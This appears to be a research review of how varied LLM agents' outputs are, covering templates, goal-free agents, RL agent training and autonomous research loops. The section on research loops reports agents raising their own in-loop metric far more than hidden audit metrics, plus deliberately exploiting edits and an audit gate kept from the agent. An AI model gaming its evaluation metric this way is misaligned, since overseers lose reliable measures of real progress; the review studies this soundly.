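| 99% and 1% | 67% | 3 |

We can't predict how varied runs will be from the number of steps alone. If a format or training method moves the typical choice from a 90–10 split to 99–1, nearly all of the variety in paths disappears.

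Real agents fall within this range. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from more than one article, at a temperature of 0.7. The agents could search for articles, retrieve one or give an answer. The ten runs on a question contained an average of 2.3 distinct action sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

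The runs averaged about five steps. Five independent 90–10 choices would give about 4.3 distinct sequences in ten runs, so Llama was close to that level and the other three models were more concentrated. (This is only a rough comparison, because an average over 200 questions combines easy ones, on which all ten runs may match, with hard ones.)

### Many paths, one product

Path variety is how much the trajectories of repeated runs differ, and outcome variety is how much their final products differ. The claim about autonomous use mainly concerns outcomes, since most users never look at the trajectory. However, the 666 paths in the example could all end in the same product.

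One reason is that many choices make no difference to the result. A coding agent may open two files in either order and still write the same fix. Each 90–10 choice has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so 20 of them give the agent 666 effective paths. If only the first choice determines the product's design, there are only 1.4 effective designs.

Tests can also make runs converge. Suppose ten runs begin with ten different repairs and nine fail the same test. The error message shows what to change in each of those nine runs, and all nine may end up with nearly the same code. Some tasks, such as looking up the date of an event, allow only one outcome. Arigbabu considers an agent robust if its trajectories vary somewhat while its outcomes stay stable and its success rate is high.

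An agent's final output can also vary between runs when the recorded steps match. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office-style tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. He scored how similar the runs were on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of tools scored 0.87, and the arguments passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, scored 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched exactly, even between runs with identical tool sequences.

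Different wording is weak evidence of different outcomes, though. The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 also comes partly from the scoring, because Yagubyan counts arguments as completely different whenever two runs call different tools at the same step. His simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so the experiment can't measure how much variety a changing environment would add.

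Some of the variety in agents' paths comes from runs going wrong. In Yagubyan's tests, the agents completed 90% of tasks correctly where their tool sequences were most alike and 61% where they were least alike. Mehta found that accuracy was 82% to 87% when a model's ten runs on a question followed at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% when they followed four or more. Harder questions explain much of the difference, but it persisted for three of the four models after he controlled for difficulty. Users would not value the variety that results when an agent tries five different searches because the first four found nothing.

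Mehta also took the most common answer from three runs. This raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points, which he contrasts with the 5 to 17 points that earlier researchers gained by voting over answers from single model calls. He attributes the small gain to early wrong actions that commit an agent to a bad trajectory, so its runs repeat the same mistake. If he is right, agents' errors may vary less than those of single calls. But the single-call figures come from another paper, so different models or tasks could explain the contrast.

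### The experiment that would settle it

The direct test would use one model and one task with many acceptable results, such as designing a small game that has to run without errors. Each run would produce one finished game. In one arm, a run would be a single model call. In the other, the model would work as an agent with tools, tests and as many steps as it needs. Judges who don't know which arm a game came from would sort the games into kinds. The researchers would then compare the two arms by the chance that two games from the same arm are of the same kind.

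The two arms should use the same amount of computing. If the agent makes 50 model calls per game, the single-call arm should also get 50 calls, for example by sampling 50 independent games and keeping the one that scores best on the agent's own tests. This also helps match the quality of the results. But choosing the best of 50 can reduce variety, so a third arm of single calls with no selection would show how much of any narrowing comes from selection alone. The final comparison should include only games of similar quality.

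Adding more arms to the experiment could locate the cause of any change in variety. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes nine ways of using a model, from a direct call to an autonomous agent, with intermediate methods such as voting over parallel attempts and a loop that generates, evaluates and refines an answer. Researchers could run all nine with the same model to see where variety falls or rises. They could also run each version with both saved tool results and live tools to measure how much variety comes from outside the model.

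The experiment would need many complete runs, because the steps within one run share a history and so aren't independent samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a kind of game that makes up 5% of the output, researchers would need 59 runs per arm. That many runs is cheap when each is a single call but can be expensive when each is an agent working for hours.

A search of preprints published since October 2025 found no study that makes this comparison, although one may exist elsewhere. Some studies include parts of it. Arigbabu compared a direct call with three kinds of agent, but used synthetic traces only to test whether his measures responded as expected. He and colleagues included a control that drew edits at random from the model's first round of proposals, without letting the model adapt to the results. Their main comparison includes the scores of those edits but not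 how varied they were.

### Whether a fixed format narrows the answers

The premise about goals and formats is easier to test, because a researcher can change the prompt and keep everything else the same. Yun and colleagues did this by comparing a full chat template with the bare text of the request. Software normally adds the template to a user's message to mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's answer should start. Some templates also include a general instruction, such as telling the model that it is a helpful assistant.

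The researchers tested five post-trained models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters on nine tasks, including answering everyday questions, completing stories and recommending books. For six of the tasks, they sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured the mean pairwise embedding distance. For the other three, they sampled 1,024 answers to one request and measured the entropy of the topics, places or titles. The bare request gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The table shows the embedding distances for one set of short stories.

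| Model | Full chat template | Bare request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT only) | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.26 | 0.37 |

(The entropy figures are harder to interpret. The formula in the paper can't give a value above 1, but many of the reported values are between 2 and 5.)

To find out which part of the template mattered, Yun and colleagues replaced the special markers with meaningless ones, then with plain labels for the user and the assistant. Meaningless markers made the answers only a little more varied. Plain labels gave more varied answers than the full template but clearly less varied ones than the bare request. The conversational format therefore seems to reduce variety even without the special markers, perhaps because the model learned during fine-tuning to answer in a certain way whenever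 it sees that format.

Raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it. Asking the model to be creative had different effects on different tasks. In a test with a Llama model, it raised the distance between short stories only from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the bare request. It made travel recommendations more varied than the bare request did, but it made book recommendations less varied.

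These models had learned to answer within a template, so the bare request was unfamiliar, and some of the additional variety may consist of worse answers. The story comparisons didn't control for quality. In a separate experiment, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template and another without it, and tested the template-trained version with both kinds of prompt.

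| Training and use | School math (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Programming (HumanEval) | Diversity, creative prompts | Diversity, short stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template in both | 39% | 31% | 16% | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Template in training only | 24% | 16% | 30% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| No template in either | 44% | 31% | 13% | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Removing the template only at the time of use increased diversity and improved programming, but badly hurt math and instruction following. The model trained and used without a template did about as well as the fully templated one on math and instruction following, and its answers to the creative prompts were nearly as varied as those to a bare request. It also beat the fully templated model on a test of general requests in which a reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers. So at least some of the narrowing isn't necessary for better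 answers. For short stories, however, training without the template recovered less than a third of the lost variety. All these figures come from one small model.

Yun and colleagues' results are decent evidence that a format can narrow output more than the task requires, at least in small models. But they can't show that agents produce narrower output than single chat calls, because an ordinary chat call already uses a template. An agent adds descriptions of its tools, a required form for each tool call, and often a plan with set headings. The experiments didn't test any of these additions or vary the goal.

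Yagubyan found that agents acted more uniformly on his specific tasks than on the four he made deliberately vague, such as a request for help in preparing for tomorrow's meetings. Similarity was 0.89 for the order of tools and 0.72 for the arguments on the specific tasks, compared with 0.79 and 0.52 on the vague ones. But the specific goals may have removed only variety that would not have been useful, since there may be only one sensible way to look up a phone number and many ways to prepare for a meeting.

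A better test would change how the goal is worded without changing which answers are acceptable. For example, researchers could ask one group of agents to write a short story and another to write one that readers will vote for. Almost any good story satisfies both requests. If the second group's stories were more alike and no better, the stated goal would have narrowed the range of stories more than necessary.

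### What agents do without a goal

Another way to test the role of goals is to remove them. If agents without a goal also settle into a few activities, goals can't be the whole cause of the narrowing.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, with a prompt that said they had no external task and could do what they wanted. The agents could store notes in a memory and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. Each run had ten cycles, and the final text of each cycle became the input for the next. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns, in which the model set up and worked on a project, designed experiments on its own behaviour, or wrote philosophy about its own nature.

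| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the six models each followed a single pattern in all three runs. If the pattern for each run had been chosen at random in the overall proportions, three or more models would have been this consistent only about 3% of the time. The models therefore probably have different tendencies, though three runs per model are too few to show how strong those tendencies are.

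Szeider used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, and such low settings make repeated runs more alike. They can't fully explain the similarity, because Grok 4 ran at a temperature of 0 and followed a different pattern each time. The prompt may also have contributed. It described the model as an agent designed for continuous exploration, which is itself a loose goal. It also gave the model little to work with except its own memory and an operator, so it was fairly natural for the model to write about itself.

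The patterns are also very broad. One o3 run designed a search algorithm inspired by ants, while a GPT-5 run built a system for organising personal notes. Szeider counts both as projects, but sorting the runs by subject would separate them. His results show that some models without a goal kept returning to the same type of activity, not that they produced the same thing each time.

Ou describes a more extreme case, in which he gave coding agents a clean computer, told them to decide for themselves what to do, and had them continue for 42 rounds. He writes that Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules, and that OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do list app. Claude varied the programming language, using Python, C or Go.

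This is an anecdote. Ou doesn't say how many times he restarted the agents, and nobody else checked how he classified the programs. He also reports that a workflow with a goal-setting role drifted over a week from useful features to trivial changes, such as renaming a variable. That workflow had four roles and the goalless setup had one, so comparing them doesn't show what effect the goal had.

Still, Szeider's runs are some evidence that a model's habits can concentrate its activity without a specific goal. They don't rule out that a goal narrows output further, because he didn't run the same agents with one. A goal can also increase variety across users, since people with different requests would get different programs. If Ou's account is accurate, people who let Claude decide what to build would all get versions of the Game of Life.

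## What training a model to act as an agent does to its variety

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models on whole agent tasks, where the reward depends on the combined result of many actions. To find out whether this makes a model's behaviour less varied, researchers need to compare the same model before and after the training. Few have done so. Most compare two training methods or observe already trained agents.

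### Learning from whole runs

ALFWorld, a household simulation, shows how the training works. The model reads a description of a room and a goal, such as putting a spray bottle in a cabinet. It then outputs commands such as "go to countertop", and the simulation returns a description of what the model finds there. Typically, the model attempts the task eight times from the same starting point. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the bottle ends up in the cabinet and 0 otherwise.

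GRPO then calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, as it does for answers to a math problem. Training makes every action in the successful attempts more probable, including pointless detours. *EPO* (2025), a paper on entropy in agent training, notes that an attempt can last more than 30 turns before any reward arrives.

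Group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO) gives more precise feedback by comparing single steps as well as whole attempts. It finds states that several attempts reached, such as standing at a countertop with no bottle on it. If the attempts that went to the toilet next did better than those that went to the dresser, GiGPO gives "go to toilet" a higher advantage in that state. It then adds this step's advantage to the advantage of the whole attempt.

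An agent's behaviour can become less varied at several points in a run. The agent may always choose the same tool, take the same steps in the same order, or write the same kind of reasoning before each action. The final product can become uniform too, but in ALFWorld the goal already requires this, since every successful run ends with the bottle in the cabinet. Training tasks often have a fixed outcome like this because a program has to score them. Research on agent training therefore mostly measures how much the agent's path varies, which doesn't show whether an agent would design the same game every time.

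### Rewarding different routes

Fu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld with GiGPO, then ran it eight times on each of 128 tasks at a temperature of 0.4. When the goal was to clean a ladle and put it on the dining table, the agent took the same six actions in all eight runs. It fetched a ladle from the dining table, cleaned it at the sink and brought it back.

Fu and colleagues measure such repetition by calculating the share of each run's journeys that went to each location, then averaging the distance between every pair of successful runs. In the spray bottle task, seven of the eight GiGPO runs went to the countertop, the dresser and the cabinet, so each location has a share of one third. The eighth run went to the toilet instead of the dresser. The distance between the two routes is $\sqrt{1/9 + 1/9}$, or about 0.47. Only 7 of the 28 pairs of runs differ,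 so the location diversity is 0.47 × 7/28, or 0.118.

Their own method, Trajectory-guided Joint Policy Optimization (TJPO), gives each run a credit $c_i$ equal to its average distance from the other runs in its group. It standardises the credits and adds them to the GiGPO advantage $\hat{A}_{i,t}$ of each step $t$:

$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}_{i,t} + \lambda\,\frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{\text{std}(c)}$$

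The credit has to differ from run to run, because a bonus shared by the whole group would disappear when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. In the spray bottle example, the unusual run is 0.47 away from every other run, while each of the others is an average of 0.07 away from the rest. With λ = 0.3, the unusual run gets a credit of about +0.8 and the others get about −0.1 each. If the unusual run had been the only one to fail, its whole-run advantage would have been −2.6, so the credit would not have made up for the failure.

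After TJPO training, the agent went straight to the toilet in three of the eight spray bottle runs, tried the countertop first in four, and kept the dresser route in one, for a diversity of 0.318. In the ladle task, it fetched a different ladle from a countertop in two of the eight runs. Location diversity rose from 0 to 0.281, and the average length rose from 6.00 to 6.25 actions. Every run in both examples succeeded.

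The table gives the averages over all 128 tasks. Fu and colleagues trained one version of TJPO to vary its locations and another to vary its types of action, such as opening, taking or cleaning.

| Training | Success | Action diversity | Location diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 91.6% | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| TJPO, rewarding varied actions | 86.8% | 0.078 | 0.100 |
| TJPO, rewarding varied locations | 90.5% | 0.060 | 0.132 |

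These gains are more modest than the examples suggest. In the spray bottle task, one unusual run among eight gave a location diversity of 0.118, so an average of 0.132 still means that most runs of a typical task follow nearly the same route. It is also unclear whether greater diversity lowers the success rate. When Fu and colleagues used a determinant to measure how widely a group of runs spreads out, the version that varied its actions matched GiGPO's success rate of 91.6%, while the one that varied its locations fell to 87.8%. They trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of these differences. Penalising repeated tokens when sampling from the GiGPO model hardly changed its location diversity, which suggests that varying the wording does little to vary the route.

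The relative gains were larger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. Diversity rose from 0.015 to 0.068 with a reward for varied sequences of directions, and from 0.009 to 0.052 with a reward for visiting different squares.

It is unclear whether GiGPO's repetition is mode collapse. Efficiency can justify it in the ladle task, where the alternative runs were slightly longer on average, but not in the spray bottle task, where the usual route took six actions and going straight to the toilet took five. Fu and colleagues show that a reward for diversity can widen an agent's behaviour, but they don't show that GiGPO had narrowed it, because they give no ALFWorld diversity figures for the model before reinforcement learning. That model may already have favoured the same routes.

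### The same model before and after training

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, made the comparison that Fu and colleagues left out. They started with the same instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave it a tool for searching a small set of paragraphs. They trained one copy with GRPO and another with SFT, using the same 200 questions. For SFT, they built example search sequences from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs held the evidence.

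The test included 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first, such as one asking for the nationality of a film's director. Each model answered every question 64 times at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | Distinct search sequences in 64 runs | Questions answered correctly at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Before agent training | 40.1 | 77 |
| After SFT | 14.7 | 73 |
| After GRPO | 45.5 | 81 |

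Reinforcement learning slightly increased the variety of searches, while imitation cut it by 63%. This is direct evidence against the view that agent training always narrows behaviour. The drop under imitation fits the earlier finding that SFT on uniform examples produces uniform output, since all 200 examples came from one procedure.

There are several reasons for caution about the GRPO result. The GRPO model was right on 33.5% of single attempts at these questions, compared with 36.3% before training, so the training may have been too weak to narrow the model's output. The count also treats "director of Film X" and "who directed Film X" as different searches, and it includes unproductive searches. Zhai and colleagues report that, in the trained model's successful runs, the original model predicted the reasoning less well than the searches. If training mainly changed the reasoning, a count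 of searches could miss any narrowing.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded the set of questions the agent can answer. The agent gained five questions and lost one, but if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur more than one time in five. The evidence for a difference between GRPO and SFT is stronger, because the agent could answer nine questions only after GRPO and one only after SFT.

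*EliteReplay* (2026) proposes measures that would suit such comparisons better. It groups correct solutions by strategy, counts the distinct strategies, and calculates what share of the original model's strategies the trained model still produces. If a model had four correct strategies before training and three afterwards, one of them new, it has retained 50% of its original strategies, although a plain count would show a loss of only one.

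*OpenForgeRL* (2026), which trains agents inside the software that people use to run them, compared an agent's choice of tools in 100 runs after SFT and 100 runs after further reinforcement learning. The share of tool calls that went to a general-purpose command line fell from 22.6% to 13.9%, as the agent called tools made for specific services instead. In another test, the agent used more of the tools each task required. These changes look more like better tool selection than a collapse onto one habit, but they don't show how much repeated runs of one task differed, because an agent can use many tools and still use them the same way every time.

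Even a clear loss of variety between the two measurements wouldn't show that agent training narrows a model more than other post-training does. To test that, researchers would have to train a second copy of the same model by reinforcement learning on single answers and compare the two copies.

### Entropy during training

Researchers often record the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities during training, and their results conflict. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning problems, describes one run in which a search agent's average entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps and the agent stopped exploring. If these figures are in nats and apply equally to each token of a 20-token search query, the effective number of queries fell from about 43 to 4.

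*Agent-World* (2026), by contrast, trained agents in many simulated tool environments and found that entropy rose steadily along with reward. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) found that entropy in ALFWorld and a shopping simulation often fell at first, then rose sharply and continued to rise and fall in cycles. A study of such a run could therefore report narrowing or widening depending on when it measured entropy.

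Training before reinforcement learning may explain some of the conflict. *E3-TIR* (2026) studied models that use tools while reasoning, and sorted the reasoning they wrote during reinforcement learning into groups with similar meaning. Late in training, the reasoning of a model that had begun with SFT fell into fewer groups than that of a model that had skipped it. This agrees with Zhai and colleagues' finding that training by imitation can reduce an agent's variety more than training with rewards does.

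Entropy at a few decisions can matter much more than average entropy. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on runs of 75 or more tool interactions, notes that an early decision can determine which sources the agent trusts and which lines of search remain open. If the agent always makes that decision the same way, varying its wording later won't reopen the other lines of search. The paper diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped rising.

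### Reasoning that ignores the input

An agent's reasoning can also stay varied on each task while becoming the same across tasks. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*. For example, an agent solving Sokoban puzzles might phrase "I should move towards the box and push it to the target" in many ways without ever mentioning where the box is.

Entropy misses this because it usually measures how much the reasoning varies for one input. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the reasoning, the entropy of all the reasoning together has two parts:

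$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z \mid X)$ is the average entropy for a single input. $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input it belongs to. Suppose there are four equally common puzzles and the agent chooses evenly among the texts available for each:

| Reasoning | Entropy for one puzzle (nats) | Entropy over all puzzles (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Puzzle identified from the text |
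|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two specific texts for each puzzle | 0.69 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 100% |
| The same two general texts for every puzzle | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 25% |
| The same eight general texts for every puzzle | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0 | 25% |

For one puzzle, two general texts give the same entropy as two specific ones. Eight general texts give higher entropy than the two specific ones, even though the reasoning is no longer connected to the puzzle at all.

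To detect template collapse, Wang and colleagues compute the probability the model assigns to each piece of reasoning given each input in the batch. They then check how often that probability is highest for the input that produced the reasoning. With 64 inputs, this would happen only 1.56% of the time if the reasoning ignored its input.

The researchers followed models through training, mainly a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, on puzzles, navigation, math and other tasks. The reasoning became harder to match to its input before success rates fell, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, a version of the matching measure correlated with success at +0.39, while the entropy measures correlated at −0.11 to −0.14. Because this research tracks the same models over time, it is good evidence that template collapse can develop during training. But a correlation of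 0.39 is moderate, so the measure leaves most of the variation in success between runs unexplained.

Wang and colleagues blame tasks where all attempts earn nearly the same reward. The advantages are then close to zero, so the model learns very little from the reward, but the KL penalty and any entropy bonus continue to change it. Wang and colleagues argue that this pressure is the same for every input and gradually removes the differences in the model's reasoning from one input to another. Their argument is more convincing for the entropy bonus than for the KL penalty. The reference model's reasoning depends on the input, so a pull towards it should help preserve those differences.

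An experiment on Sokoban supports the role of reward. Wang and colleagues sorted the puzzles into quarters by how much the reward varied across repeated attempts, and trained separate models on each quarter. The success rate was 21.1% for the quarter with the most variation and 11.0% for the one with the least. The measure of mutual information was also higher for the quarter with the most variation, at 0.95 compared with 0.73.

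In a related test, selecting puzzles with varied rewards throughout training raised success from 12.9% to 23.6% and the mutual information measure from 0.83 to 1.80. Keeping all the puzzles and training only on the best and worst attempts at each raised success to 16.8% but lowered the measure to 0.20. An agent can therefore improve while its reasoning becomes less specific, at least by this measure.

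### The order of tools and what the agent gives them

Evidence about released agents is harder to connect with training. The six models Yagubyan tested were more consistent in the order in which they called tools (0.87) than in the arguments they passed to them (0.69). He compares tool orders by counting the insertions, removals and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. If one run searches email, looks up a contact and schedules a meeting, and another skips the lookup, they differ by one change in three steps and score 0.67.

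The score for arguments is the number of matching entries divided by the number of distinct entries across both calls. Suppose two calls to a calendar tool have the same date, time and length, but different titles. The two titles count as separate entries, so three of five entries match and the score is only 0.6. An average of 0.69 can therefore reflect quite small differences between runs.

Yagubyan suggests that post-training caused the gap. Training examples probably show many tasks of the same type solved with the same sequence of tools but different names and dates, so the model learns the sequence more firmly than the details. He didn't test this. All six models had already been through post-training, and he leaves the effects of fine-tuning to future research. A simpler explanation is that his agents had only ten tools to choose from but countless ways to word a search or an email,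 so arguments would probably vary more than tool order even without post-training.

The models differed significantly in how consistently they ordered their tool calls, from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1 mini. Training may explain this, but so may size or many other differences between the models. About 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, which fits the concern about early decisions in *Long-MDR*.

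### When repeating the same route is useful

People who delegate a task often want the agent to do it the same way every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts consistency as part of reliability. Users lose trust in an agent that approves a request in one run and rejects the same request in the next. Changes in the sequence of actions make it harder to audit whether the agent follows the rules, and changes in cost make budgeting harder. Varying the steps also has little benefit for a user who only wants the result.

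A fixed route becomes a problem when the usual option is unavailable. Fu and colleagues tested this on 15 ALFWorld tasks, each with suitable objects in two kinds of location. In one condition, the user told the agent to avoid one kind of location. In the other, the agent discovered during the run that it couldn't use those locations. The TJPO agent in this test had a stronger diversity reward (λ = 0.5).

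| Condition | Success with GiGPO | Success with TJPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| User rules out a kind of location | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| A kind of location is unavailable | 77.9% | 85.4% |

The researchers blocked each kind of location in turn, so an agent with one fixed route would lose it in only half the cases. If the GiGPO agent still succeeded 99% of the time when its usual route was open, its overall rate of 77.1% implies that it succeeded about 55% of the time when the user ruled that route out. Its other routes had therefore become harder to use but had not disappeared. TJPO's eight-point advantage is promising but uncertain, because the comparison used only 15 tasks and one training run per method.

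An agent could also do well on such a test without varying its route by default, by taking the same efficient route whenever it is open and switching when the user asks or an action fails. In the terms Dierking and colleagues apply to viewpoints, it would have a concentrated default but remain steerable. Agent training could reward this directly by blocking the usual route in some practice tasks.

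## Narrowing in autonomous research loops

A workflow might narrow a model's output even if the model's weights stay fixed. In an autonomous research loop, an agent tries to improve a machine-learning system by editing its code, and a program measures whether each edit helped. These loops are a good test of such narrowing because they select edits by score and show the model the results hundreds of times in a row.

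### From one edit to the next

In a study posted in August 2026, He and colleagues adapted autoresearch, a short open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In one task, the agent starts with a script that trains a small language model for five minutes. The trained model might have a loss of 3.500 nats per token on validation text. The agent reads the script and a summary of earlier attempts, then describes a change in one sentence and writes the code for it. For example, it might lengthen the warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises to its full value, from 200 steps to 240.

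The software applies the edit and runs the script. If the rule is to keep any improvement above 0.005 and the loss falls to 3.490, the software keeps the edit, and the next proposal builds on the changed script. If the loss rises, or falls by 0.005 or less, the software restores the earlier version. The agent then reads in the summary what worked, and the loop begins again.

The other tasks were to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions, to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school math, and to improve a program that writes prompts for a question-answering model. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent, with five runs of the pretraining task and three of each of the others.

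### Different lines, the same kind of change

He and colleagues measured surface diversity as the average number of characters that must change to turn one accepted edit into another, over the last 20 accepted edits. For semantic diversity, they embedded the one-sentence descriptions, clustered them, and counted the clusters that had gained a member in the last 20 iterations. They also measured what they call mechanism entropy by sorting edits into nine categories, such as optimiser settings, architecture and data, and computing the entropy of the categories over the last 20 accepted edits.

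Over 500 iterations, surface diversity hardly changed on any task, but the number of semantic clusters fell by 50–70%. On the instruction-tuning task, mechanism entropy fell from 1.76 nats at iteration 30 to 1.18 at iteration 300, equivalent to going from 5.8 equally common categories to 3.3.

In one pretraining run, the agent's edits became less varied over time. In the first 51 iterations, it changed an optimiser setting, replaced the normalisation layers, trained on longer passages, and added dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Five sample edits from iterations 257 to 289 all changed the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule. One lengthened the warm-up from 200 steps to 240, and a later one shortened it to 220. By iteration 200, 74% of the accepted edits on this task were of this type.

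The pattern doesn't depend on how a language model described the edits. Entropy fell from 1.72 to 1.21 nats across 300 edits labelled by hand, and a program that read the code directly classified 71% of late edits as optimiser or schedule changes. The instruction-tuning results were similar with GPT-5.2, with Llama 3.3 70B, and with Aider, a coding agent that writes its edits in a different format. In a single run of 1,000 iterations, entropy fell further, to 0.94 nats. In a small test outside machine learning, where the agent tried to speed up a program that analyses logs, the number of clusters fell from 11 to 5 in 150 iterations.

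### How much of the improvement was real

A loop can improve its own metric without improving the system. To check for this, He and colleagues tested each system on an audit metric that the agent never saw. For instruction tuning, the agent tried to raise the share of answers that a judge preferred to a fixed reference, and the audit used tests of general knowledge and instruction following. After 300 iterations, the gain on the audit metric was only 38% to 49% of the gain on the loop's own metric. On a further set of tests that no part of any loop used, the gain was 35% to 46%of the loop's own.

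When the researchers applied 12 well-established improvements one at a time, an average of 93% of the gain transferred to the audit tests, compared with 11% for eight edits designed to exploit the in-loop test. For pretraining and school math, the tasks on which they tried the established improvements, this is convincing evidence that a low percentage doesn't simply mean the audit tests are harder to improve on. It is less convincing for instruction tuning, where the percentage compares points of win rate with points of test accuracy.

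They also ran two controls. In one, they raised the agent's temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, which varies the wording of an edit more easily than its purpose. This barely helped. Mechanism entropy ended at 1.24 nats instead of 1.18, and the change in transfer was within the variation between runs.

In the other control, they drew edits at random from 200 that the model had proposed in the first iteration. Between 74% and 81% of the gain transferred, but the in-loop gain was only about half as large. Multiplying the in-loop gain by the share that transferred gives the approximate gain on the audit metric:

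| Task | Ordinary loop, in-loop gain | Ordinary loop, audit gain | Random draws, in-loop gain | Random draws, audit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (nats per token) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| Instruction tuning (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| School math (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Prompt writing (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

On the audit tests, 300 rounds of adapting to results did only slightly better than random draws from the model's first ideas. This comparison can't establish that the variety of those ideas explains the small difference, because the random draws also improved the in-loop metric less and so had less opportunity to overfit to it. The ordinary loop's gap between the in-loop metric and the audit tests was much smaller at iteration 60 than at iteration 300. A fairer comparison would stop the ordinary loop when its in-loop gain matched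 that of the random draws.

### Selection, history and the supply of easy improvements

He and colleagues suggest three causes of the narrowing. The model prefers certain kinds of edit from the start, some kinds pass the acceptance test more often, and the record of accepted edits makes the model propose more of the same. If the model proposes category $c$ with probability $\pi(c)$, and edits in that category pass with probability $\alpha(c)$, then

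$$\text{share of accepted edits in } c \;\propto\; \pi(c)\,\alpha(c)$$

This formula also shows why accepted edits can become less diverse even when the model's proposals haven't narrowed. In the invented example below, the model proposes the same mix of edits throughout. Early on, all kinds pass equally often. Later, the easy improvements to architecture and data have run out, but small adjustments to the optimiser still pass at the old rate.

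| Kind of edit | Share of proposals | Early pass rate | Share of accepted edits, early | Late pass rate | Share of accepted edits, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Architecture | 30% | 20% | 30% | 5% | 12% |
| Data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 8% |

The entropy of accepted edits falls from 1.03 to 0.64 nats, although the model behaves exactly as before. If the model then started to copy its record and proposed edits in the proportions 80%, 12% and 8%, the optimiser's share of the next accepted edits would be 94%. Selection and history would both have contributed, and we couldn't separate their effects using the accepted edits alone.

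The published results don't separate these causes. Surface diversity and mechanism entropy cover only accepted edits, and He and colleagues report no acceptance rates and no run without the summary of past attempts. The cluster count could help if it includes rejected proposals. They once describe it as a count over the stream of proposals, which suggests that it does, but their definition is unclear on this point. If it covers only accepted edits, it could fall because fewer edits are accepted. For example, if only three edits were accepted in the last 20 iterations, at most three clusters could have gained a member.

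One variant provides weak evidence against history as a strong cause of narrowing. The agent also received a written reflection on its past attempts at every step, and mechanism entropy ended at 1.27 nats, slightly higher than in the ordinary loop. The evidence is weak because a reflection may encourage new ideas in a way that a plain record does not.

A better test would use the script from iteration 300 and collect 100 proposals with the summary and 100 without it, before any selection. The difference between those two sets would show the effect of history. Comparing the set made without the summary with 100 proposals for the original script would show how much the changed code narrows the options. Each proposal would come from an independent single call, a baseline the study lacks.

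### Widening the search

As a remedy, He and colleagues propose Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling (DAPS), which changes the workflow but not the model. At each step, the model produces eight candidate edits. DAPS gives each candidate a weight of $1/p$, where $p$ is its category's share of the last 20 accepted edits, and draws one candidate in proportion to the weights. Suppose 12 of the last 20 edits changed the optimiser and one changed the data. An optimiser edit then has a weight of 1.67 and a data edit a weight of 20. If seven candidates change the optimiser and one changes the data, the data edit has a 63% chance of running, compared with 12.5% if all eight were equally likely.

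DAPS also keeps a memory of the last 200 accepted descriptions and rejects any candidate whose description is too similar to one of them. Every ten iterations, an audit gate compares the in-loop gain with the audit gain and, if the gap is too large, restores the last version that passed this check. The agent learns of the reversal but never sees the audit scores.

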